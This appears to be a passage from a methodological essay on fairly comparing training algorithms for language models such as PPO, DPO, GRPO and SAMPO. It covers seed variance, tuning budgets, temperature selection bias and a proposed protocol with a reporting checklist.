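One of the paper's arguments is too strong. It notes that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of scores that the starting model gets from different seeds. But that range is for single tests, and many of the papers reporting these improvements averaged 16 to 64 attempts per problem. If a single test has a standard deviation of six points, the average of 16 tests has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a three-point gain can be real even if it is well within the range for single tests.

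Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging the results of at least ten tests and giving each model its best temperature. Choosing that temperature on the test problems brings back the selection effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 11 temperatures, and the best of 11 equally good ones looks about 1.6 standard deviations better than it is. The developer should choose the temperature on other problems.

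Repeating the test also says nothing about whether a second training run would turn out the same. If training runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and single tests with $\sigma_{\text{test}}$, the average of $n$ runs tested $m$ times each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{nm}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of three points between training runs and six points between tests of the same model, testing one trained model 40 times leaves an uncertainty of 3.1 points. Testing four trained models ten times each takes the same number of tests and reduces the uncertainty to 1.8 points. Using more test problems also helps. Verma reports that an evaluation on 36 samples ranked the models differently from one on 500.

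### Tuning every method

In 2026, Wang and colleagues made a serious attempt to compare algorithms for training agents evenly. They put GRPO, DAPO and several relatives in one codebase, ran each with its default settings, and then searched over the settings specific to that method. On ALFWorld's household tasks, changing one of DAPO's resampling settings, apparently the number of attempts it allows, from two to three raised its success rate by 22 percentage points. For GSPO, which clips a ratio averaged over a whole sequence, narrowing the clipping range raised success by three points, and narrowing it again lowered success by ten. Stopping the search at a different setting could therefore have made either method look good or bad.

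The team set no fixed budget for the search and kept tuning a method until its success rate varied little over the last 20% of training. A difficult method could therefore get many more trials than an easy one. A method stuck at a 20% success rate would also meet the stopping condition, since the rate only had to be stable.

The study's algorithm, SAMPO, combines the kinds of clipping, advantage and resampling that did best in its experiments, and improves on GRPO by an average of 25.2%. Like Lite PPO, it was tested on the same tasks used to choose its components. Testing it on new tasks would show how much of the gain carries over.

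Singh and colleagues gave their baseline a better chance by also comparing their prompt-selection method with a GRPO run whose learning rate fell during training.

### Ease of use as a merit

A supporter of DPO or REINFORCE can argue that equal tuning is the wrong test, because people choose these methods to avoid extensive tuning. If PPO needs an expert and a long search to win by 0.7 points, most developers are better off with the simpler algorithm, and a test that provides the expert hides PPO's main drawback.

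*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that PPO training on UltraFeedback took three days on a large cluster, after about ten hours spent training the reward model. DPO took nine hours on a cluster that was no larger. In the time needed to train one PPO model and its reward model, a developer could train nine models with DPO and keep the best.

This is a good argument about which method to use on a limited budget. It doesn't establish which method can reach better results when a laboratory is training one important model and has months for tuning. A paper should state which of the two questions it answers.

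How easy an algorithm is to tune also depends on how much tuning other people have already done. The DPO search in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* ended at settings that an earlier project had published, so the full search for those settings took more than nine trials. A good public recipe can make PPO easy to tune as well.

To measure how easy each algorithm is to tune, a developer can run it with 20 random settings. The developer then repeatedly draws a few of those runs at random, picks the one with the best validation score and records its test score. Plotting the average test score against the number of runs drawn shows how well each algorithm performs after one, five or 20 runs. An algorithm that is easy to tune scores well from the first run, while one that benefits more from tuning may overtake it later. If one algorithm's runs take longer, the horizontal axis should show computing time instead.

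### A protocol for comparisons

A comparison that avoids the problems above could proceed as follows.

1. Put both algorithms in one program that shares everything the algorithms do not define, including the masks, the reward code and the generation software. Check the program where the algorithms should coincide. PPO with λ = 1 and one update per batch should give the same policy gradient as vanilla policy gradient with the same value model.
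2. Set the search budget before starting, in trials for a question about settings or in computing time for a question about cost. Give shared settings such as the learning rate equally wide ranges. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the search for both algorithms.
3. Choose settings, checkpoints and sampling temperatures on validation problems, and use the test problems only once those choices are final.
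4. Train the chosen settings again with new seeds. The scores from the search contain the luck that selected them and should not enter the final average.
5. Cross the components that the algorithms could share. For PPO and DPO, a larger batch and a moving reference give four versions of each algorithm, or eight in all. Advantage normalization has no counterpart in DPO, so it needs a separate test within PPO.

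This procedure takes a lot of compute. Ten trials per algorithm, three more seeds for each of the best three, and 16 new seeds for the winner come to 35 runs, or 70 for two algorithms before any crossing. A team that can run only three final seeds per algorithm can still report the smallest difference it could reliably detect, which the usual formula puts at about 2.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation between seeds is two points, a lead of less than about 4.6 points would often go undetected. The true limit is somewhat higher because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

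Readers can judge the result only if the paper reports:

- the exact version of the code and the complete configuration, including defaults
- the kind of reward, and the reward model or checker itself where possible
- the range searched for each algorithm, the number of trials, and the runs that failed
- any settings taken from earlier work
- the rule for choosing settings and checkpoints, and the data used for it
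- the score of every final seed, not just the average
- the number of tokens generated and the computing time, including the reward model's training
- the test's prompt format, temperature, top-p, length limit, number of attempts, hardware and software versions
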